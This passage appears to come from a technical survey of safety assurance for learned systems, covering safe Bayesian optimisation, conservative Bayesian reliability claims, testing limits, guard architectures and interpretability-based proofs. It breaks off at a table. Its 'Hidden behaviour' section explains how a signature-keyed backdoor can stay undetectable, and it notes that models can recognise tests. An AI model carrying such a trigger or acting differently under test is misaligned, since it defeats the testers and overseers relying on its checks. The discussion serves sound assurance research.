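The main objection to SafeOpt concerns $B$. The complexity it limits is a quantity called the RKHS norm (after reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that a kernel can describe). *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains it by splitting the function into a sum of smooth and rapidly varying patterns. If pattern $j$ has weight $w_j$ in the function and weight $\lambda_j$ in the kernel, then

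$$\text{norm}^2 = \sum_j \frac{w_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Rapidly varying patterns have a small $\lambda_j$, so even a slight ripple can make the norm large. A pattern with $w_j = 1$ adds 1 to the sum if $\lambda_j = 1$, and 100 if $\lambda_j = 0.01$.

Engineers rarely know enough to set a value for this quantity, and measurements alone cannot give an upper limit on it. The simplest function that passes through a set of exact measurements has a norm no larger than the true function's, and the true norm may be larger because the function may dip sharply between the measured points. Fiedler and colleagues write that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt had replaced the theoretical multiplier with a guess. Published projects used 2, 3 or 4.

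To test whether this matters, they generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each. Every run had 20 trials, and the versions that used a complexity limit were allowed a failure probability of 1%.

| Safety rule | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
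| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Complexity limit 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Complexity limit 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Complexity limit 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Slope and noise limits | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

SafeOpt's guarantee is that at most 1% of runs will be unsafe on each function, which matters to an engineer who has only one robot. On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe with a multiplier of 2, and 1,338 were unsafe with a complexity limit of 2.5. A team that tested the limit of 2.5 on many functions might miss this failure, because the average rate across functions is below 1%.

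A deliberately high guess is safe but may be useless. With a limit twice the true value, about two thirds of the runs never started exploring. Even with the correct limit, 30% of runs never started.

The kernel's settings are another source of error. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites safety violations caused by wrong settings. Many projects now fix these settings in advance, though it is often unclear how to choose them for an unknown function.

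### A slope limit instead

Fiedler and colleagues' repair, LoSBO, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. Engineers supply a limit $L$ on the slope of the function and a limit $E$ on the measurement noise. After measuring $y$ at one setting, LoSBO admits another setting a distance $r$ away if

$$y - E - Lr \ge 0.$$

If the measured margin is $y$ and the noise is at most $E$, the true margin at that setting is at least $y - E$. With a slope of at most $L$, the margin can fall by at most $Lr$ at a setting a distance $r$ away. So with a measured margin of 0.9, noise of at most 0.1 and a slope of at most 2, the rule admits every setting within 0.4 units. If the limits on noise and slope are right, every trial is certain to be safe. The Gaussian process only determines which safe setting to try next, so a bad guess for its multiplier can waste trials but cannot cause an unsafe one.

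LoSBO had no unsafe runs in the experiment and the best final performance. However, Fiedler and colleagues set its slope limit 10% above the value they had calculated from the true function, which nobody tuning a real robot could do. They argue that engineers can at least reason about a slope, since it measures how sensitive the robot is to a change in its settings, whereas an RKHS norm has no such everyday meaning. Menn and colleagues have since used the method to tune a car's steering controller.

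Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that the slope is usually unknown too. In their example of how steep it can be, a controller that multiplies an error by 0.9999 at every step makes the error die away, but at 1.0001 the error grows about 22,000-fold in 100,000 steps. A tiny change in a setting can therefore ruin performance near the edge of stability, and a slope limit that allows for this would make LoSBO extremely cautious everywhere else.

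### Attempts to replace the assumption

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as they depend on a complexity limit. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) says that finding a reliable limit that is not too cautious is still an open problem. One of its practical suggestions is to calculate the norm from data and multiply it by a safety factor, but that factor is also a guess. Theorists often still assume that the limit is known, as *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) does.

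Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues estimate the limit during the search, building on an earlier method called *PACSBO* (2024). After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far and takes one of the largest norms among them as $B$. The estimate was too low for two of 200 artificial functions, well within the 10% they allowed. They then tuned two settings of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm must balance upright, and all 30 iterations were safe.

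The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm behaves like another random draw from the same source as the 1,000. This was reasonable for the artificial functions, which were generated in a similar way, but nothing ensures that it holds for a pendulum. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function.

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) base their method on that belief and drop the norm. Engineers describe how they think the unknown function could look, and a computer draws random functions that fit both the description and the data. The interval at each setting runs from the lowest draw to the highest. For one function on a grid of 100 settings, about 2,300 draws give 99% confidence that the intervals miss the true function with probability at most 10%.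 The draws need no trials on the robot, and the functions may include sudden jumps. The researchers tuned a real pendulum over 20 iterations without a violation. The method lacks SafeOpt's worst-case guarantee, because the 10% applies to functions drawn from the engineers' description. A real function of a kind the engineers did not describe may fall outside the intervals far more often.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, keep the norm and estimate it by extrapolation. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and calculate the norm of the simplest function through each set of points. This norm rises towards the true value. For certain kernels, theory predicts the shape of the curve, so they can fit it and estimate the value it approaches. In 16 tests with known norms, their estimated upper bounds were within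 0.6% of the true norm. One was too low, by less than 0.002%, so even this method needs a small safety factor.

The method requires exact measurements over a dense grid, with up to 513 points for one setting and 6,561 for two. Engineers can meet this requirement when replacing a slow controller with a fast approximation, because they can safely query the slow one on a computer. Wenzel and colleagues did this for a simulated chemical reactor, and the resulting error bound held at all 10,000 points they checked. For a robot whose safe settings are unknown, measuring the whole grid would mean trying settings that might crash it.

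## The case for tightening the bound with operating evidence

The zero-failure rule does not take into account how engineers built a system. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0001 needs about 30,000 failure-free uses, however much verification the developers did. Researchers at City, University of London, think this wastes evidence. In their view, an assessor should start with a cautious belief based on what is known about the design, then tighten it as the system operates without failure.

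Bayes' theorem is the standard way to combine an assessor's belief before operation with the operating record. The assessor describes that belief as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure probabilities. The theorem reweights each possible value by how likely the operating record would be if that value were correct, which gives the assessor's belief after operation.

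A prior must assign a weight to every possible value of the failure probability. An engineer may have good grounds for 90% confidence that this probability is below 0.00001, but no grounds for deciding how to distribute that 90% below 0.00001 or the other 10% above it. Assessors often use a mathematically convenient curve to supply the missing weights. The choice of curve hardly matters if the record contains plenty of failures. But a safety-critical system may have none, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the unsupported part of the prior can then lead to dangerously unsound conclusions.

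Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs that the assessor can defend. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, so the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion, and the assessor claims no more than that.

### The reactor that prompted the method

The method's background is the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that its protection software was originally allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence for this figure was strong enough, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. At one stage, people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident in the stricter figure, they could treat the looser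 one as certain.

Before the software has operated, this reasoning almost never works. Suppose an assessor has a doubt of $x$ that the failure probability is above $y$. In the worst case, that doubt concerns a system that fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as

$$x + y - xy.$$

To plug one in 1,000 into a wider safety calculation, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in one in 10,000.

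Failure-free operation quickly lowers the worst-case chance of failure, because it rules out a system that always fails. If we are 99% confident that the probability of failure per demand is at most 0.0005, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.0105 before any operation and 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands.

### Placing belief where it hurts the claim most

Assessors often want to state a bound on the failure probability instead of the chance of failure on the next use. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree $t$ that the failure probability is at most $e$, and wants to claim only that it is at most a larger figure $p$. The system then completes $n$ independent uses without failing. If its failure probability is $x$, the chance of such a run is $(1-x)^n$, so the assessor applies Bayes' theorem by multiplying the belief in each $x$ by this chance. The assessor's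 new confidence in the bound $p$ is the reweighted belief in values up to $p$, divided by the total reweighted belief.

To find the lowest possible confidence, we place each share of belief where it does the claim most harm:

- The share $t$ has to lie between 0 and $e$. It supports the claim wherever it lies, so the worst place is where the failure-free run shrinks it most. A failure-free run is least likely at the highest value in the range, which is $e$.
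- The share $1-t$ has to lie above $e$. Anything between $e$ and $p$ would support the claim, so the worst place is beyond $p$. There, the failure-free run shrinks it least at the lowest value, just above $p$.

The worst-case confidence is therefore

$$\frac{t(1-e)^n}{t(1-e)^n + (1-t)(1-p)^n}.$$

With $t = 0.9$, $e = 0.00001$ and $p = 0.0001$, after 10,000 failure-free uses $(1-e)^n$ is 0.905 and $(1-p)^n$ is 0.368. The two shares shrink from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.814 and 0.037, so confidence in the claim rises from 90% to about 95.7%. Confidence passes 95% after about 8,300 uses, compared with about 30,000 under the zero-failure rule.

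The formula is easier to read as odds, the ratio of belief for the claim to belief against it. For small $e$ and $p$,

$$\text{odds after} \approx \frac{t}{1-t}\,\exp\big(n(p-e)\big).$$

Design evidence sets the first factor and operation multiplies it by the second. If the design evidence is weak, the method needs more operation than the zero-failure rule:

| Starting confidence in $e$ | Confidence in $p$ after 10,000 failure-free uses | Failure-free uses needed for 95% |
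|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.5% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 71.1% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 95.7% | 8,300 |

With these values of $e$ and $p$, the method saves testing only if the starting confidence is above about 56%. Driverless cars show the same pattern at a far larger scale. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a strong starting belief cuts the number of fatality-free miles needed from 275 million to 69 million, while a weak one raises it to 476 million.

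The claim also requires more failure-free uses as $p$ approaches $e$. With 90% starting confidence, a claim of 0.000012 needs about 374,000 failure-free uses, compared with 250,000 under the zero-failure rule. No record, however long, can support a claim below $e$, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that any of the 90% probability lies below $e$.

Bishop and colleagues consider this too pessimistic for a real expert, who would surely revise their view after an enormous failure-free record. One remedy is to state a second, smaller confidence in a much lower figure, but people are poor at judging such extreme values. The other is to state a probability that the system has no faults at all, which sets $e$ to 0. Enough failure-free operation can then support any claim. The paper suggests that experts would find a belief in zero faults easier to defend for a very simple system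 with some formal verification. A neural network that finds runways in photographs is not such a system, although a simple monitor around it might be.

### What the two confidence levels mean

The drop from 30,000 uses to 8,300 comes with a change in what the 95% means. Under the zero-failure rule it describes the test procedure, whereas in the Bayesian calculation it is a degree of belief about this particular system.

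A test of 8,300 uses is weak evidence by itself, because a system just worse than the limit would pass it about 44% of the time. The assessor reaches 95% confidence only because they put the probability of such a system at 10% before the test. If that 10% should have been 50%, their confidence after the test should be about 68%.

The worst-case prior also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. Suppose they have the same 90% starting confidence and 1,000 failure-free uses, but now want the chance that the next use fails. If the remaining 10% of belief stays on a failure probability just above 0.0001, the worst case for the earlier bound, that chance is 0.000018. Moving the 10% to near 0.001 raises it to 0.000049, the true worst case, because such a system fails ten times as often and still has a fair chance of completing 1,000 uses without failure.

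A prior that is conservative in one calculation can therefore give an optimistic answer in another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe this conservatism as "relative, not absolute". They add that the worst-case prior is only a belief the assessor could have held without contradicting the evidence, not what the assessor actually believes.

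### One failure in the record

Early versions of the method covered only failure-free records. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to systems that occasionally fail, and even a single failure drastically changes the calculation.

The chance of one failure at a given point in a record of $n$ uses is $x(1-x)^{n-1}$, which is zero when $x$ is zero. The assessor said only that the failure probability is probably below $e$, so the worst case can now put the whole share $t$ at zero, where a failure is impossible. The failure eliminates that share, so the confidence falls to zero and no amount of later operation can restore it.

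To avoid this, the assessor has to justify a lower limit $l$, the best failure rate that such a system could achieve. For vehicles, Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it from accidents that no control system could prevent, such as a burst tyre on a motorway. In the running example, the worst place for the share $t$ is then $l$, and the confidence is

$$\frac{t\,l(1-l)^{n-1}}{t\,l(1-l)^{n-1} + (1-t)\,p(1-p)^{n-1}}.$$

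This form holds once the record is longer than $1/p$ uses, until it is so long that $e$ becomes the worse place.

If $l$ is one in a million, one failure in 10,000 uses leaves the assessor with 19.5% confidence instead of 95.7%. Getting back to 95% takes about 54,000 uses in total with no second failure, or about 123,000 if $l$ is one in a billion. The ordinary one-failure rule requires about 47,000.

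Assuming a more modest limit on how reliable the system could be helps the claim. A system that fails once in a million uses could fail within the first 54,000 through bad luck. Such an early failure is extremely unlikely for a system that fails once in a billion uses, so an assessor who takes that as the best case has to give more weight to the possibility that the system is poor.

The number of extra failure-free uses needed to restore the previous claim after a failure levels off for systems with very long records. Zhao and colleagues show that it approaches $1/e$, which is 100,000 in this example.

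### Confidence bootstrapping

Someone has to authorise a system's operation before any operating evidence exists. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this a cyclic dependency, because the uncertainty is too great to justify deployment but only deployment can resolve it. Companies usually respond by deploying on a small scale and expanding if nothing goes wrong.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast such an expansion can go. They ask how much further the system can operate before the risk of a mishap exceeds an agreed level, such as 5%, and call this amount of operation the confidence horizon. They do not try to show that the system meets an extremely low failure rate over its whole life.

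In the simplest version, the assessor has a belief $P$ that the system has no dangerous faults and will never cause a mishap. They say nothing about how bad it is otherwise. After $N$ uses without a mishap, the chance of at least one in the next $M$ is

$$\frac{(1-P)(1-q)^N\left[1-(1-q)^M\right]}{P + (1-P)(1-q)^N},$$

where $q$ is the failure probability of a faulty system. The method uses the worst value of $q$. A system with a very high $q$ would already have failed, and one with a very low $q$ probably won't fail soon, so the worst value lies in between.

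If an assessor is 92% confident that a system is fault-free, and it has run 1,000 times without failing, the worst $q$ for the next 5,000 uses is about one in 2,700. A system with that failure rate would have a 69% chance of surviving the first 1,000 uses and an 84% chance of failing during the next 5,000. Since the assessor gave only an 8% chance that the system was faulty, the overall risk of failure in those 5,000 uses is just under 5%.

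The risk depends almost entirely on the ratio of future to past operation, so each stage can be a fixed multiple of everything before it. With $P = 0.92$ and a 5% risk, the multiple is 5. The first 1,000 uses support another 5,000, and if those go well, the total of 6,000 supports another 30,000. With $P = 0.82$, the next stage can only be as long as the past record, and with $P = 0.5$ only a fifth as long, so 1,000 uses support 200 more.

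For an assessor who starts out 92% sure that a system will never fail, operating it adds less confidence than these large stages suggest. That assessor already puts the risk of the system ever having a mishap at no more than 8%, and the first 1,000 uses only bring the risk for the next 5,000 below 5%. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a very large future stage comes mostly from the starting belief. Their method does more for an assessor who starts at 50%, which is too low to justify large-scale use, because it raises that assessor's confidence in a small next stage to 95%.

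Managers plan in months, and a growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. For a multiple of $k$, a mishap-free period of length $t_{\text{past}}$ then supports a future period of

$$\left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t_{\text{past}}.$$

With $k = 5$, a year without mishaps supports about another 17 months instead of five years.

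In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles at a restricted site, such as a mine, for two years. It then adds ten vehicles a month, and the horizon falls to about 10 months when production starts. If the company instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. The slower start gives managers more time to react before they run out of supported operation.

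The method works only if the mix of situations stays the same. The system must also stay the same, unless engineers can show that a change makes it no worse. An assessor can plausibly believe that a simple monitor in a controlled site has no faults, but can hardly believe this of the software that drives a car on public roads. The assessor can assume instead that the failure probability is below some very small figure, but the simple calculation is then accurate only for a short time. With a figure of 0.00001, the risk that the calculation ignores reaches 1% after 1,000 uses.

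A single mishap also destroys the belief that the system has no faults, and all the confidence that depends on that belief. Bishop and colleagues think this is the right response early on, when a mishap would be a strong warning, but it becomes less reasonable later. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has nearly a 10% chance of failing during its first 1,000, so some systems that meet their target will still have an early mishap. The method as published cannot distinguish these systems from bad ones.

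### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the uses are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Their method lets the assessor express doubt about independence instead of assuming it.

Their model adds one quantity, $\lambda$, the chance that a failure follows a failure. If $\lambda$ equals the overall failure probability $x$, the uses are independent. If it is larger, failures come in clusters, with long failure-free stretches in between. The chance of $n$ uses without a failure is

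$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

In the extreme case of $\lambda = 1$, the second factor is 1, so the chance is $1-x$ however large $n$ is. A system that starts in a failure-free stretch never leaves it, so 100,000 successes are no better evidence than one.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao show that even a small doubt of this kind eventually makes a failure-free record count against the system. Suppose the assessor in the running example gives a probability of 1% to clustered failures. The worst case puts this 1% just above $p$ with $\lambda = 1$, where the record barely shrinks it. The confidence becomes

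$$\frac{t(1-e)^n}{t(1-e)^n + 0.01(1-p) + (0.99-t)(1-p)^n}.$$

It rises to a peak of about 98.1% after 44,000 uses and then declines, to 92% after 200,000 uses and 38% after 500,000.

The decline occurs because the method places the favourable belief at a failure probability of exactly $e$, or one in 100,000. A system with that failure probability would get through 500,000 independent uses without failing less than 1% of the time. After such a run, a flawed test is a more plausible explanation than luck. The test cases may have been too easy, or the answer checks may have missed failures. For the runway network, the testers might have flown only during a long spell of clear weather.

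A belief in zero faults removes the decline in confidence, because a faultless system would never fail, however long it ran. The possibility of clustering still caps confidence. With a 70% belief in zero faults and a 5% belief in clustering, confidence can never exceed about 93%.

Salako and Zhao also describe cases where a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a record with none. Isolated failures, each followed by a long run of successes, are evidence that failures do not cluster. They conclude that assessors should check before testing whether a long enough failure-free record could bring them from their starting belief to the required confidence, because the test is futile if it couldn't.

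### Records that omit the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that an accurate log can still mislead. They consider a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous action (a miss). Some logs record the type of each failure, while others record only that the monitor failed.

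When there are no failures, worst-case reasoning makes up for the detail missing from the coarser log, and both logs give the same result. But after one failure, assessors using the two logs can reach very different conclusions.

Suppose both assessors assume that the monitor's total failure probability is at least some small value, but neither has a separate minimum for misses and for false alarms. In the worst case, a good monitor might produce only misses. A false alarm in the detailed log would then rule out a good monitor, and that assessor's confidence would fall to zero permanently. The assessor with the coarse log sees only "a failure", which a good monitor could have produced, and concludes that enough further operation will restore confidence in the claim.

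The remedy for the zero is the same as before, but the assessor now has to justify a lower limit for false alarms and another for misses. Even then, the detailed log can require far more decisions than the coarse log. In one of the paper's calculations, the monitor fails after about 900 billion failure-free decisions. With the detailed log, the assessor then needs about 10 trillion more to restore 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as with the coarse log.

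This is compatible with the guarantee of conservative Bayesian inference, which covers every prior consistent with the stated beliefs, but only for the evidence and failure model used in the calculation. An assessor who has lost the record of each failure's type can still get a safe answer by repeating the detailed calculation for every possible combination of types and taking the lowest confidence. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

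Better logs would avoid the problem, but they are hard to produce for a monitor that intervenes. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, nobody can observe whether the vehicle would have crashed without the braking. Analysts have to simulate that outcome, and Salako and Muhammad do not model the errors that the simulation may introduce.

### Whether anyone can justify the starting belief

Critics can object that the method only moves the difficulty from the operating record to the number $t$, which nobody has proved. Past judgements give reason for concern. Bishop and colleagues' 2022 paper cites early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose control software was certain to destroy it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments* (2024), by the same authors, adds the Boeing 737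 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, where assessments made before operation were badly wrong.

They reply that nobody can avoid a starting belief. A company that puts a system into service, even on a small scale, must already think it reasonably safe, and the method requires the company to write down how confident it is and why. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with past systems that passed similar verification and finding the fraction that later proved free of dangerous faults. The assessor should then lower that fraction to allow for doubts about the data. Formal interview methods, like those used in US nuclear risk assessments, can make the remaining judgement easier to inspect.

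Assessors who disagree about $t$ can also calculate how much extra operation would make up for the disagreement. In the running example, lowering the starting confidence from 90% to 50% adds about 24,400 failure-free uses to the requirement, and lowering it from 50% to 10% adds the same number again. If the company can carry out the extra operation, the parties need not agree on $t$. This works well for moderate claims. For the most extreme claims, the extra operation is impractical, and the assessors have to rely mostly on the starting belief.

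The reply is weaker for learned systems than for the reactor software that prompted the method, because few learned systems have a long service history from which to take the fraction. Zhao and colleagues would base most of the belief on a simple safety monitor that engineers can verify by ordinary means, much like the fallback in a Simplex architecture. But how often a monitor prevents an accident depends on which errors the network makes, so engineers have to establish its effectiveness separately for each network. Zhao and colleagues write that how to support beliefs strong enough for driverless cars still "requires investigation". For a runway network without an independent monitor, the defensible starting confidence may well be below 56%, and conservative Bayesian inference would then require more failure-free approaches than the zero-failure rule does.

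## The case that bounds without understanding are not enough

Sceptics accept that testing can show that a runway-detection network misses fewer than one runway in 1,000, but they argue that testing is not enough for systems whose failure could kill hundreds of people. Those systems must fail so rarely that no feasible amount of operation could confirm the rate, so most of the confidence has to come from knowing how the system works. Engineers largely understand how a conventional flight computer works, but they don't have that understanding of a trained network.

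### How long a test would have to run

A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that even a system failing at exactly that rate would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems, so the total risk would be higher.

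Under the zero-failure rule, it takes about three billion failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours on average. That is about 340,000 years for one system. Ten thousand copies would have to run day and night for 34 years without a single failure.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure of a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The wait would be 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once.

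A Bayesian calculation doesn't help an assessor who starts with no opinion about the system. Littlewood and Strigini show that after $t_0$ hours without a failure, such an assessor should put the chance of surviving another $t$ hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%, and the assessor can be 95% sure of only about 53 more hours without failure. A strong prior belief improves these figures, but they then depend mostly on the belief. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a system will probably run for a million hours, an assessor must already have believed roughly that before the test.

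Testing faster than real time can help if a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers would wait about 1.3 years for the first failure instead of 1.1 million. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so the computers they had in mind could not have run its tests much faster than real time.

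Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that computers are now fast enough to simulate very long tests. But the simulator may not reproduce real use, and the program that checks the answers may miss errors, and these doubts limit the reliability that engineers can claim. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a common reading of their 1993 paper, that nobody can ever support a claim stronger than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They argue that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

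### Extrapolating from repaired faults

Engineers repair software when it fails, so it should become more reliable over time. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. If the extrapolation were trustworthy, engineers would not have to test the final version for thousands of years.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs at the first recorded stage and on 0.077% after five more repairs. On the fitted curve, each repair divided the failure rate by about four. At ten inputs per second, the aircraft requirement corresponds to about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ failures per input. The curve reaches that rate after 23 repairs.

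But engineers can't repair a fault until it causes a failure, and the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to cause one. (The match with the length of the failure-free test is a coincidence.) For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve holds far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was about 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

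A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the models mostly leave this out. The omission matters more for a neural network, because retraining it after a failure can change every weight and disrupt behaviour that was correct before.

### Several versions and a vote

Engineers protect against hardware breakdowns by installing several copies of a component, and they can try something similar with software. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one execution in a million and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about

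$$3p^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}.$$

At one execution a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli point out that this figure depends entirely on independence. Without it, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

Experiments have contradicted the assumption. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even versions written without any contact between the teams tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. If $\theta$ is the chance that a version fails on a particular input, the chance that two versions both fail on a randomly chosen input is

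$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

Independence would give only the first term. Suppose two runway networks each miss 7% of runways in haze and none in clear air, and 1% of approaches are hazy. Each network then misses 0.07% of runways overall. If their misses were independent across all approaches, both would miss the same runway once in about two million approaches. If their misses are independent only within haze, both miss it once in about 20,000 approaches, a hundred times as often.

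A second network can still be worth adding, and in this example it cuts misses by a factor of 14. But shared failures must be almost as rare as the system failures engineers are trying to rule out, and such a low rate is hard to prove. If shared failures occurred once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of showing none, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the networks fail independently.

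### What knowledge of the design adds

Regulators approve aircraft software without 340,000 years of testing. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute this to engineers' knowledge of why the software works. Engineers identify the hazards and write requirements that would prevent them. They must then show that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the code implements the specification, and that any code that serves no requirement is harmless.

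This work gives them reason to believe that the software has few or no dangerous faults. If they are 95% confident that it has none, they can use confidence bootstrapping to justify roughly the first 100,000 hours of service with 10,000 hours of failure-free testing.

This argument fails for the runway network, because the network has no full specification to check and nobody can trace its weights to a requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby think the necessary understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning. Formal proofs do not scale to large networks either, so engineers must again rely on testing, which the 1993 papers found insufficient for the strictest claims.

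Bloomfield and Rushby would still allow learned components in critical systems, but they would trust them as little as possible and surround them with guards, which are simpler systems that check or override them. If a guard also needs learning, a simpler or different system should guard it. The outermost layers should be conventional software that engineers can verify. This hierarchy extends the idea behind Simplex, and it can support a strong claim about the system with only a weak claim about the network.

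The proposal is least convincing when the guard relies on perception. A guard on a driverless car must detect where the other vehicles are, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this usually requires machine learning. They suggest using different kinds of sensors and networks and narrowing the conditions in which each operates. But the shared-failure problem applies to these networks too. A learned guard can also miss new kinds of objects because, as the National Academies committee explains, a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its training classes apart. If a new kind of object differs only in other features, the classifier can mistake it for a familiar one, and a guard built on the same features would raise no alarm.

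The argument is also weaker for less dangerous uses. Bloomfield and Rushby think that when the failure rate does not have to be very low, operating experience and statistical testing can support a plausible case with only limited analysis of the design.

### Hidden behaviour

Testing can also fail if someone has tampered with the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a person who trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no efficient test will find.

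One way to do this uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the person who tampered with it wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original. To find an input that reveals the difference, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

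An ordinary failure-rate bound can still be true of such a model, because the hidden behaviour never appears in service if nobody supplies a signed input. But an attacker with the key can supply one at any time, and the operational profile used in the tests then no longer describes how the system is used. Models that recognise tests raise a related problem even without an attacker.

The result is also evidence that understanding would not fully solve the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain kinds of network, even an inspector with all the weights could not efficiently tell a tampered model from a clean one. They studied deliberate tampering, however, and did not show that ordinary training produces behaviour this well hidden.

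### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

If sceptics are right about the value of understanding, explaining how a network works should make it easier to prove limits on its behaviour. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on a very small version of the transformer, the kind of network used in language models. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it follows.

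The researchers trained 151 models from different random starting points. Each model received four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run each model on all of them and find its exact accuracy. The average was 99.92%. They then looked for shorter calculations that still guaranteed some minimum accuracy over all inputs.

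Their inspection showed that the models give each number a weight that grows rapidly with its size, then copy the number with the most weight to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so if a sequence contains 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, 50 gets about 77% of the weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

One group of proofs uses the fact that the model's output depends on a weighted average. Suppose the input is 50, 20, 7, 31. If the model is correct on every simpler sequence that contains 50, ends in 31 and uses at most one of the other two values, it must also be correct on the original. The proof therefore checks only sequences with at most three different values, and the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. If the model fails on any of the simpler sequences, the proof counts the original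 as a failure, even though the model may get it right.

Even shorter proofs use the fact that the model gives small numbers little weight. They treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst about what the model copies from them. Some also split a component that barely changes into its average and a small remainder, and assume the worst only about the remainder.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
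|---|---|---|
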